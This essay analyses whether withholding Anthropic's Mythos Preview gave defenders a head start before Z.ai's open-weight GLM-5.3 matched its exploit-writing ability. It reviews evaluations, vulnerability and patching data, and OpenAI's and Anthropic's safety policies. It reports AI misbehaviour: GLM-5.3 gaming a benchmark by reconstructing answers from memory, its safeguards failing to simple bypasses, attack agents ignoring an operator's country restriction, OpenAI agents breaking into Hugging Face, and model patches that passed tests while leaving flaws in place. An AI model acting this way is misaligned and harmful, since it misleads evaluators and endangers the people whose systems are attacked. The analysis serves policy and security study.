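Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reasons to welcome the finding that GLM-5.3 nearly matched one of its models. The finding supported Anthropic's warning that the capability would spread, and it made a rival's release look careless. Admitting it did Anthropic little harm, since it had stronger models by then. CAISI has no model to sell, although it belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI. In its 17 September assessment, which Fasano and colleagues quote, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight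 model at hacking.

CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 of 16 points (61%) on ExploitBench, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That is slightly above the 57.2% CAISI recorded for Mythos Preview in July. CAISI counted the best of three tries for GLM-5.3 and may have tested Mythos Preview differently, so the scores don't show that GLM-5.3 was better. But they do support Anthropic's finding that the two models were close at this kind of work.

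The Japanese report is mainly about tests by Japan's AI Safety Institute, which nearly missed the model's ability. On the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below GLM-5.2. According to the logs, it had never submitted anything for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the testers changed three settings for how their software handled the model's reasoning, GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the top tier, which means controlling what the attacked program does next, on eight of the 41 flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2.

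Z.ai's own score is equivalent to about 8.70 points, so the company does not seem to have exaggerated. Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, or about $17 each. If the institute had stopped after its first run, it would have badly underestimated the model. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can adjust the settings as often as necessary.

The Japanese institute also warned against reading too much into the exploits. They worked against the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, but it was tested alone, without the further protections that surround it in a real browser. The flaws were also already public, so the model's training data might have included the fixes, or even working exploits.

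Irregular, a security research firm, planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memory may not have distorted the ranking much. But because CyberGym uses known flaws, memory makes it a poor guide to whether a model can find new ones. The vulnerabilities that Z.ai and its partners reported in real software are better evidence of that ability.

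Irregular also tested whole attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 completed none because it could not sustain a long chain of dependent steps. Closed models began making this kind of progress with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders, and Epoch AI's index put it six to seven months behind.

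GLM-5.3 was therefore roughly equivalent to Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, but probably weaker at carrying out a long attack from start to finish. Exploit writing was one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding Mythos Preview, so even this partial equivalence matters. In most of Anthropic's simulated tests, GLM-5.3's safeguards failed to prevent misuse, while the safeguards on Claude models prevented it.

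Attackers still needed suitable hardware, though they could rent servers. Even at one byte per parameter, the full model needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. The model's Hugging Face page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

### Whether the least cautious developer ended the head start

On the more pessimistic reading of this case, one company's release ended the head start within five months of Anthropic's announcement, and Anthropic could not have prevented this by being more cautious. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called GLM-5.3 a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking abilities. The model was released nearly six weeks before the earliest date in Graham's April estimate. In June, Anthropic still expected other companies to need 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai took less than three.

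For exploit writing, this reading is largely right. Glasswing's partners had a head start of 143 days, plus the weeks before the announcement, and they kept whatever repairs they had made. After 28 August, Anthropic could add little protection by continuing to withhold Mythos Preview, except against attackers who lacked the hardware or skill to run GLM-5.3 or needed a model better at long attacks.

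But Z.ai was the least cautious developer only in that it released first. Its release ended the head start because the model was good enough, and the company had shown more caution than its Chinese rivals. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying open weights. He saw the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open models. On this more hopeful reading, the companies whose release dates matter most had begun to show restraint.

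If no other developer put an equivalent model within attackers' reach during those 14 days, Z.ai's delay lengthened the interval from 129 days to 143, for Glasswing's partners as well as Z.ai's own.

A longer delay might have helped defenders much more. Kimi K3, the next best open-weight model in Z.ai's exploit tests, scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench. Z.ai took about two months to get from 24.4% to 54.4%. If its rivals needed as long to catch up, Z.ai could have given defenders roughly two more months by waiting, though a rival might already have had a better unreleased model.

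### What two weeks could achieve

Two weeks is long enough to find many software flaws using a model like this, but seldom long enough to repair them everywhere. A web company that scans its own code can fix a flaw and update its servers within days. A flaw in an operating system takes much longer because of the patch gap. The delay was therefore most useful to companies that run their own software and were among Z.ai's chosen partners, and much less useful to the small teams that Z.ai said the release was meant to help.

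The time spent on safeguards probably helped even less, given that they often failed in Anthropic's tests a month later. Filters could still protect Z.ai's hosted service, but attackers could download the model instead.

Two weeks was also too short for a full outside evaluation. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was finished 22 days after that model's release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 was published 20 days after the weights came out. The results from Irregular and the Japanese institute followed at the end of October. On 2 October, five weeks after GLM-5.3 became downloadable, the Japanese institute was still reporting, from tests of GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

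Z.ai had also set the approximate length of the delay in advance, and it published the weights on schedule. A serious discovery by its partners could in principle have changed the date, but Z.ai announced no condition that the model had to meet. Anthropic had made the wide release of Mythos-class models depend on having safeguards that worked. A developer that sets a date knows from the start how long it will wait, without the risk that an unmet condition will delay the release for longer than it would like.

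### Example, pressure or ordinary business

Anthropic's example clearly influenced how Z.ai presented the delay. Z.ai's promise to admit more partners "through a consistent and responsible process" echoed Project Glasswing, according to Baptista and Chen. Wagner called the plan "a kind of 'Project Glasswing' with Chinese characteristics" that treated openness as an asset. The name "trusted access" also recalls OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. But Z.ai copied only the staged start, and offered its release as an alternative to Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to keep restricting access to their models' full hacking ability.

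Outside pressure may have contributed to the delay. Axios reported on the day of the announcement that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, and a Chinese company that wanted Western users had reason to look responsible. The break-in at Hugging Face had also made people more nervous about AI models that could hack. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models that could hack nearly as well as the best available models would probably speed up attacks, and he linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. His warning came too late to explain the delay, and Z.ai did not extend the delay in response.

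The delay may also have had a commercial motive. Moonshot had planned a similar gap for Kimi K3 in July, so Z.ai was not the first Chinese developer to announce a model up to two weeks before publishing its weights. Such a gap lets a company sell access before anyone else can host the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscription and usage prices for GLM-5.3 from before its weights were published, which suggests that Z.ai had the same opportunity. Z.ai may have added a safety reason to a delay that cost it little money.

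The public evidence doesn't distinguish between these motives. Anthropic's example probably explains why Z.ai involved security partners and talked about safety, while commercial convenience better explains why it waited only two weeks. The evidence that restraint was spreading would be much stronger if Z.ai had waited until its partners had repaired the worst flaws, at the risk of losing users to Moonshot or DeepSeek.

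## Attacks and repairs after GLM-5.3 became downloadable

The length of a defensive head start matters only if attackers do serious harm once it ends. Since 28 August 2026, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, attackers have had a model roughly as good as Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits. Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, and did so sooner after disclosure, but nobody has shown how much GLM-5.3 contributed.

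### Lambert's argument and the predictions he disputed

In early October Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that made Mythos Preview frightening, and that little seemed to have changed even though its weights had been public for over a month. He thought a leak would have caused more security incidents, but by speeding up existing trends rather than suddenly increasing risk.

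On 30 October, Lambert (2026) reprinted the passage in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, along with the April statements he had found exaggerated. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states' hackers got the model. Anthropic had written that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Lambert thought the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was more reasonable. Mowshowitz had predicted that Mythos would give attackers zero-day exploits for essentially all software, and that chaos would result.

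In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, gave a similar warning that the world was only months away from AI models that would dramatically accelerate cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Fasano and colleagues were more measured after GLM-5.3 came out, judging that its weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do but expecting defenders to benefit too. Simple methods defeated those safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

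None of these people said how much damage would prove them right. Lambert described his opponents as predicting that current open-weight models would cripple digital infrastructure, which goes further than most of the statements he quoted. Wiblin and Mowshowitz were talking about April, when software makers had not yet repaired most of the flaws Mythos Preview could find. GLM-5.3 became available to attackers 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. If the repairs made in between prevented a disaster, a calm September is evidence that the head start worked. When Lambert draws conclusions about April from what happened in September, he assumes that those repairs made little difference, which is the point in dispute.

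### Black October

Later that month, people began to speak of "Black October" after a run of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities. The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites. News of the flaws leaked early, and PHP's maintainers scheduled emergency fixes, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, reports that exploit attempts reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official disclosure. Attackers also used the flaws against Palo Alto Networks equipment whose owners had left the management pages open to the internet, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026).

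GitLab, a system that programmers use to store and manage code, had two critical flaws. One affected 12 years of releases, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). Attackers used the other against Alpine Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, according to Arghire's *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (2026). Silcock's *Is this the new cyber normal?* (2026) lists eight such episodes from about a week. In one, somebody accidentally posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat.

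On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He conceded that he should have defined "fine", and that the word undersold what was coming for anyone who had not expected turbulence. He now expected companies to be forced into an expensive change in how they work with software. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a new era of instability. But he still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. He thought only the first had happened so far, and reports of overstretched incident responders seemed to him a sign that the system was working.

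The revised claim is narrower and fits the evidence better, but plenty of harm can occur before public infrastructure fails. Ezra and Zhang describe a campaign that began on 31 August, three days after GLM-5.3's release, in which a single operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack a widely used print-management server. The operator exploited two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and the first break-in came less than four hours after the work began. The security firm GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model and ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries. The campaign came nowhere near collapsing public infrastructure, but it would be wrong to say the schools were fine.

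### About twice as many exploited flaws

Each publicly recorded vulnerability gets an identifying number, called a CVE. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%.

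The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed steady, but the number has doubled. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026, with seven weeks of the year left. A company that must respond whenever attackers start using a flaw in its software therefore has, on average, about twice as many emergencies.

These numbers are rough. Miravi's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* cites an earlier VulnCheck report that counted only 422 exploited flaws among more than 40,000 from 2025, or about 1%. Compared with that figure, the number has more than tripled. Part of the difference is probably due to flaws from 2025 that attackers first used later. If so, the number for 2026 will rise too.

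Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited vulnerabilities, warns against dividing exploited flaws by recorded ones. More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of recorded flaws even if software is no worse, but does not raise the number known to be exploited. If this explains part of the doubling in recorded flaws, the steady share hides a rise in the proportion exploited among the kinds of flaw that people always recorded.

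Better detection, such as using more decoys, can inflate the count of exploited flaws, however. In November VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patients' records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five newly published flaws within 24 hours, and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. VulnCheck added eight OpenEMR flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, while the US government's list had none of them. Still, a clinic running the same software would have faced those attacks too, with one day to install the repairs.

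### Why no single model explains the increase

Much of the change in attacks and repairs came before GLM-5.3 became downloadable, so its weights cannot have caused it. In July, Carrier Management (2026) quoted an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future as saying that the average time attackers took to exploit a vulnerability had fallen from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. Microsoft's regular update that month repaired 622 vulnerabilities, a number Ullrich (2026) called staggering in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*.

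Recorded flaws increased faster afterwards. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 in the first eight months of the year, about 240 a day. VulnCheck's total on 13 November implies a rate of about 570 a day from the start of September. The two trackers count slightly differently, but a difference of a few per cent cannot explain the increase. GLM-5.3 may have contributed, since anyone could use it to search for flaws. But other strong models were also on sale, and Anthropic launched a free scanning service for open-source projects in October.

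The rise in recorded flaws also reflects more work by defenders, who report most of them. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searches with AI, but many researchers and companies run these searches, using many tools. VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with only 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that organisations were clearing old backlogs and that many open-source projects were getting sustained scrutiny for the first time. Reporting rules alone can also change the count. Epoch AI gives the example of Linux, which began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes after it gained the right to issue its own in February 2024.

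Attacks are even harder to trace. The print-server campaign ran on an open-weight model, but its date does not show that the model was GLM-5.3, because GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and others were also available. An exploit for a published flaw gives little sign of whether a person or a model wrote it. In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws discovered by AI. One of its researchers told Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, that AI was so far helping research more than attacks. That may have changed by the autumn, but the totals cannot show whether it did, because they are consistent with a large contribution from GLM-5.3, a small one, or one mainly to defence.

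### From finding a flaw to installing a repair

In April, Lambert had asked in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* how much people could clean up with months of private access to a model like Mythos, and what they would never fix. A model can find a possible flaw in hours, but people need much longer to confirm it, write a patch and install it. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. On installation, Infosecurity Magazine reported Moody's finding that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

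Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a breakdown by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity of its 7,349 entries on 2 November:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, with no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
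| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the valid flaws they knew about. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, while Anthropic's total of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000.

The true record is better than this. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists published patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported (about 12%), whether or not the maintainers replied to the report. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, so the 15 fixes may partly reflect late updates. Some duplicates may be flaws that others had already found and repaired. Most importantly, the ledger leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired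 in their own products. According to APNIC, Mozilla has used AI to find and resolve hundreds of flaws in one release cycle. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck ends its critique by advertising its own products.

Even at 12%, most of the reported flaws had no published patch after seven months, and more reports could make this worse. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything it had. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, had assessed 25 such reports by early November and found that 19 described no vulnerability and the other six were low severity. The people who must reject false reports are often the ones who write the patches. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, an article on a June forecast, had already described people as the bottleneck. The year's total has since far exceeded that forecast.

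Models can also write patches, but not yet well enough to remove this limit. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities under varied conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had low success rates, often closing only some of the routes or adding checks that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Mierczuk and colleagues still think models can help if skilled engineers supervise them closely. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, but the most dangerous flaws are often difficult to repair.

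### How published patches help attackers

In June Anthropic tested how well models exploit the patch gap, the period when attackers can learn from a patch that many users have not yet installed. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview, working without human help, produced 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards switched off, also produced some exploits, but fewer.

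In June those safeguards still kept most attackers from using this ability. Four months later Epoch AI showed that a downloadable model had it too, at least against Firefox. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. In each case it produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The model never refused, and no provider's safeguards intervened.

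Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment, so an attacker starting from nothing would have paid more than $1,000. The attacks on the latest versions depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla repaired it on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

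Even so, the Firefox result affects the value of a head start. While only vetted defenders and guarded services have a strong model, installing a published patch late is fairly safe. Once attackers have an equivalent model, delaying any patch becomes risky within days. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its title figure from the security firm Rapid7's report on the third quarter of 2026. Attackers may not even need the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about.

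Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, which may still be too slow when an exploit takes less than two days to develop. Weekly updates would make little difference for hospitals and public utilities, which may take months to install a patch.

### How many repairs fit into a head start

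An invented example can combine these speeds. Suppose defenders know of 5,000 flaws on the day their head start begins, about as many as Anthropic has reported to open-source projects. At the slow rate, maintainers publish 30 patches a month, close to the ledger's average of 31 over seven months. At the fast rate they publish 600, close to Microsoft's 622 in July. Suppose also that each patch takes three months to reach the machines that need it, the typical delay Moody's found. If *N* is the number of known flaws, *r* the monthly rate, *H* the head start in months and *d* the installation delay, the number of flaws repaired on users' machines before attackers arrive is

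min(*N*, *r* × (*H* − *d*)),

as long as *H* is longer than *d*.

| | Slow rate (30 a month) | Fast rate (600 a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Patches published in 5 months | 150 | 3,000 |
| Patches published in 12 months | 360 | 5,000 (all) |
| Flaws repaired on users' machines within 5 months | 60 | 1,200 |
| Flaws repaired on users' machines within 12 months | 270 | 5,000 (all) |

Restraint does more than buy time, because repairs last. If defenders install 1,200 patches in five months, those 1,200 flaws are permanently useless to attackers, whoever releases a model afterwards. This is the best reason to value even a short head start, but it applies only to finished repairs. At the slow rate, 4,940 of the 5,000 flaws are still open on users' machines when a five-month head start ends, and attackers can exploit them even though defenders know about them.

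Unrepaired flaws are also becoming harder to keep secret. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that other people are rediscovering the same flaws more often as models improve. From January 2027 the company will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days for other flaws. It allows exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. The shorter deadline may speed up repairs, but it also puts more pressure on the maintainers who are already the bottleneck.

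Another reply is that repair capacity limits safety more than time does. In the example, five months of repair at the fast rate fix more than four times as many flaws as twelve months at the slow rate. The fast rate is twenty times the slow one, while the longer head start is less than two and a half times the shorter, so faster repair seems to offer far more than a longer head start. But the fast rate was achieved by one of the world's richest companies, repairing its own products. A volunteer project cannot match it just by receiving more reports, and funding for more maintainers would take time to have an effect.

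The length of a head start also matters more than the number of published patches suggests. If users take three months to install a patch, patches published in the last three months of a head start reach them too late, and a head start shorter than three months doesn't protect them at all. Extending the head start from 5 months to 12 at the slow rate therefore multiplies the flaws repaired on their machines by 4.5, though it multiplies published patches by only 2.4. Faster repair makes each extra month more valuable until the backlog is gone. One more month repairs 30 more flaws on users' machines at the slow rate and 600 more at the fast one.

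The example counts all 5,000 flaws equally, but attackers would probably exploit only some of them. If they would eventually exploit 1.4%, only 70 flaws matter. Maintainers working at the slow rate could patch those 70 in under two and a half months, and users would have installed the patches before the middle of the sixth month. Nobody can identify exactly those 70 in advance, and the share may grow as exploits become easier to write. But Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's practical advantage came partly from recognising which flaws were serious, so early access may help defenders most by letting them repair those flaws first.

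## What developers' safety policies say about a less cautious rival

In 2023 Google and Anthropic released chatbots they had been holding back, within four months of a rival's release. Leading developers have since published safety policies that set out which protections a dangerous model needs. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models led on hacking in 2026, also explain in their policies what would change if a rival didn't use such protections. OpenAI may weaken its safeguards under stated conditions, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet its highest standards if others don't. But when OpenAI had to apply its policy to a very capable hacking model in August 2026, it strengthened its safeguards.

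### OpenAI's exception

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two danger levels for hacking. A model is "High" if it removes existing limits on attackers, for instance by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well.

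The exception, headed "Marginal risk", lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires for a kind of ability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", with evidence to support that claim.

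OpenAI's own leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the leaders can reject. Nobody outside the company has to agree that a rival has been careless or that the overall risk would stay the same.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. Whenever its advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce this step publicly. OpenAI could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because similar models were already available, without declaring that it had used the exception. Outsiders would find this hard to detect.

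A rival's release is not supposed to make a developer's own model count as less dangerous. OpenAI tracks only harms that people could not have caused with existing tools, and its example is the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI compared each model with the latest rival model instead, every release would make the next one seem to add little risk.

The exception seems to have stayed in place. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with Californian and European law, but said the older document was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

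### Anthropic's change of approach

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made a stricter promise, committing the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

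Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The latest version, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives competition as the reason for the change. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

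Anthropic's policy now separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic may also justify proceeding with a risky model partly by citing the risks that other developers' models already pose. If it does so when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually make the final decision, but if the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

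Anthropic has also made commitments that can raise its standards. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary. If only one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

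The promise to delay while in the lead is consistent with how a head start works. But both promises of delay apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The policy sets danger thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not for hacking. The change log doesn't show that a hacking threshold was removed since February, so Anthropic seems to have withheld Mythos Preview in April at its own discretion. Five days before announcing that model, Anthropic had added a statement that it might pause even where its commitments about competitors did not apply.

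| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger level for hacking | High and Critical | None |
| If a rival lacks comparable safeguards | May lower its own, on stated conditions | May cite rivals' risks to justify going ahead, and must publish the comparison |
| If the company is clearly ahead | No special rule | Will delay until it has a strong safety case, for models that can automate AI research |
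| Who decides when rivals matter | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal group | The board and the Trust, if the comparison plays a major role |

### The case for and against exceptions

The case for an exception is that once attackers can download an equally capable model without safeguards, a strict developer's safeguards may bring no benefit and mainly inconvenience its honest customers. Filters that block exploit writing also block defenders, as Hugging Face found after its break-in in July. Some customers will move to the less careful rival, which then has more money for its next model.

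Including exceptions in a policy is also more honest. A company that promises to hold back no matter what may break that promise as soon as it becomes hard to keep. If the company states its exceptions in advance and has to announce when it uses one, outsiders at least know what to look for.

Critics objected to both companies' changes. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's exception within a day of its publication. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described the new document as better organised than the old one but in effect "not much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how certain it must be that its safeguards work. That vagueness matters more once there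 is an exception, because it is hard to tell how far a company has lowered its standard if nobody knows exactly what the original required.

The more basic objection is that one developer's exception gives the next developer a reason to use its own. In a hypothetical example, Developers A, B and C sell equally capable closed models with safeguards that stop 95%, 85% and 60% of misuse attempts, respectively. Of every 1,000 attempts, attackers make 600 with Developer C's model, which is the easiest to misuse, and 200 with each of the others.

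| | A stops | B stops | C stops | Successful attempts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original safeguards | 95% | 85% | 60% | 280 |
| A and B stay slightly above C | 65% | 65% | 60% | 380 |
| A and B match C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 400 |

Under a plain exception, A and B can cite C and drop to its level of protection, which raises the number of successful attempts from 280 to 400. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the less cautious rival helps only a little, because A and B can still settle just above C. It prevents two companies from undercutting each other in turn, since they cannot each be more protective than the other.

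The result depends on how easily attackers can switch models. If they all used C's model from the start, 400 attempts would succeed in every row, and the extra caution of A and B would protect nobody. An exception makes most sense in that case, and OpenAI could then most easily conclude that lowering its safeguards would not increase the overall risk.

Even then, A's and B's caution is useful in case C later improves. Suppose C raises its safeguards to 90%. If A and B have kept their original standards and attackers all move to the weakest model, now B's, 150 attempts succeed. If A and B have dropped to 60%, 400 succeed. If A and B lower their standards, C also has less reason to improve, assuming its policy contains the same exception, because it can cite their weaker safeguards. OpenAI's wording, unlike a plain exception, partly guards against this because OpenAI would have to raise its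 safeguards again to remain more protective than C.

The comparison with a rival is much less useful when the rival publishes its weights. OpenAI could easily test such a model and confirm that its safeguards were poor. But because users can remove those safeguards, almost any filter on a closed model would be "more protective". The main remaining restriction would be the requirement not to increase overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

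### The pause on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI applied its framework to a model with more dangerous hacking abilities than any before it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for a forthcoming model called Astra, to better isolate and monitor its systems. On 7 August, after new test results for Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

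According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), smaller-scale work continued under the stricter controls, while some larger training runs for future versions of Astra stayed on hold. The company restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August, after new safety requirements were in place, but still held back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI did not stop development completely. For a Critical model, the framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did this for the large run, setting the requirements before it resumed training. It can also argue that its new controls were the standard the framework called for. But it interpreted "halt" loosely, because some development continued while it was still devising protections.

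By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it had rated so highly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI's experts gave the model a widely used browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It went from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the operating system within 12 hours.

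Irregular was slightly less alarmed than OpenAI. It found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened". If they meant the same thing, OpenAI chose the more cautious rating on mixed evidence and took on stricter requirements as a result.

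### What OpenAI released, and to whom

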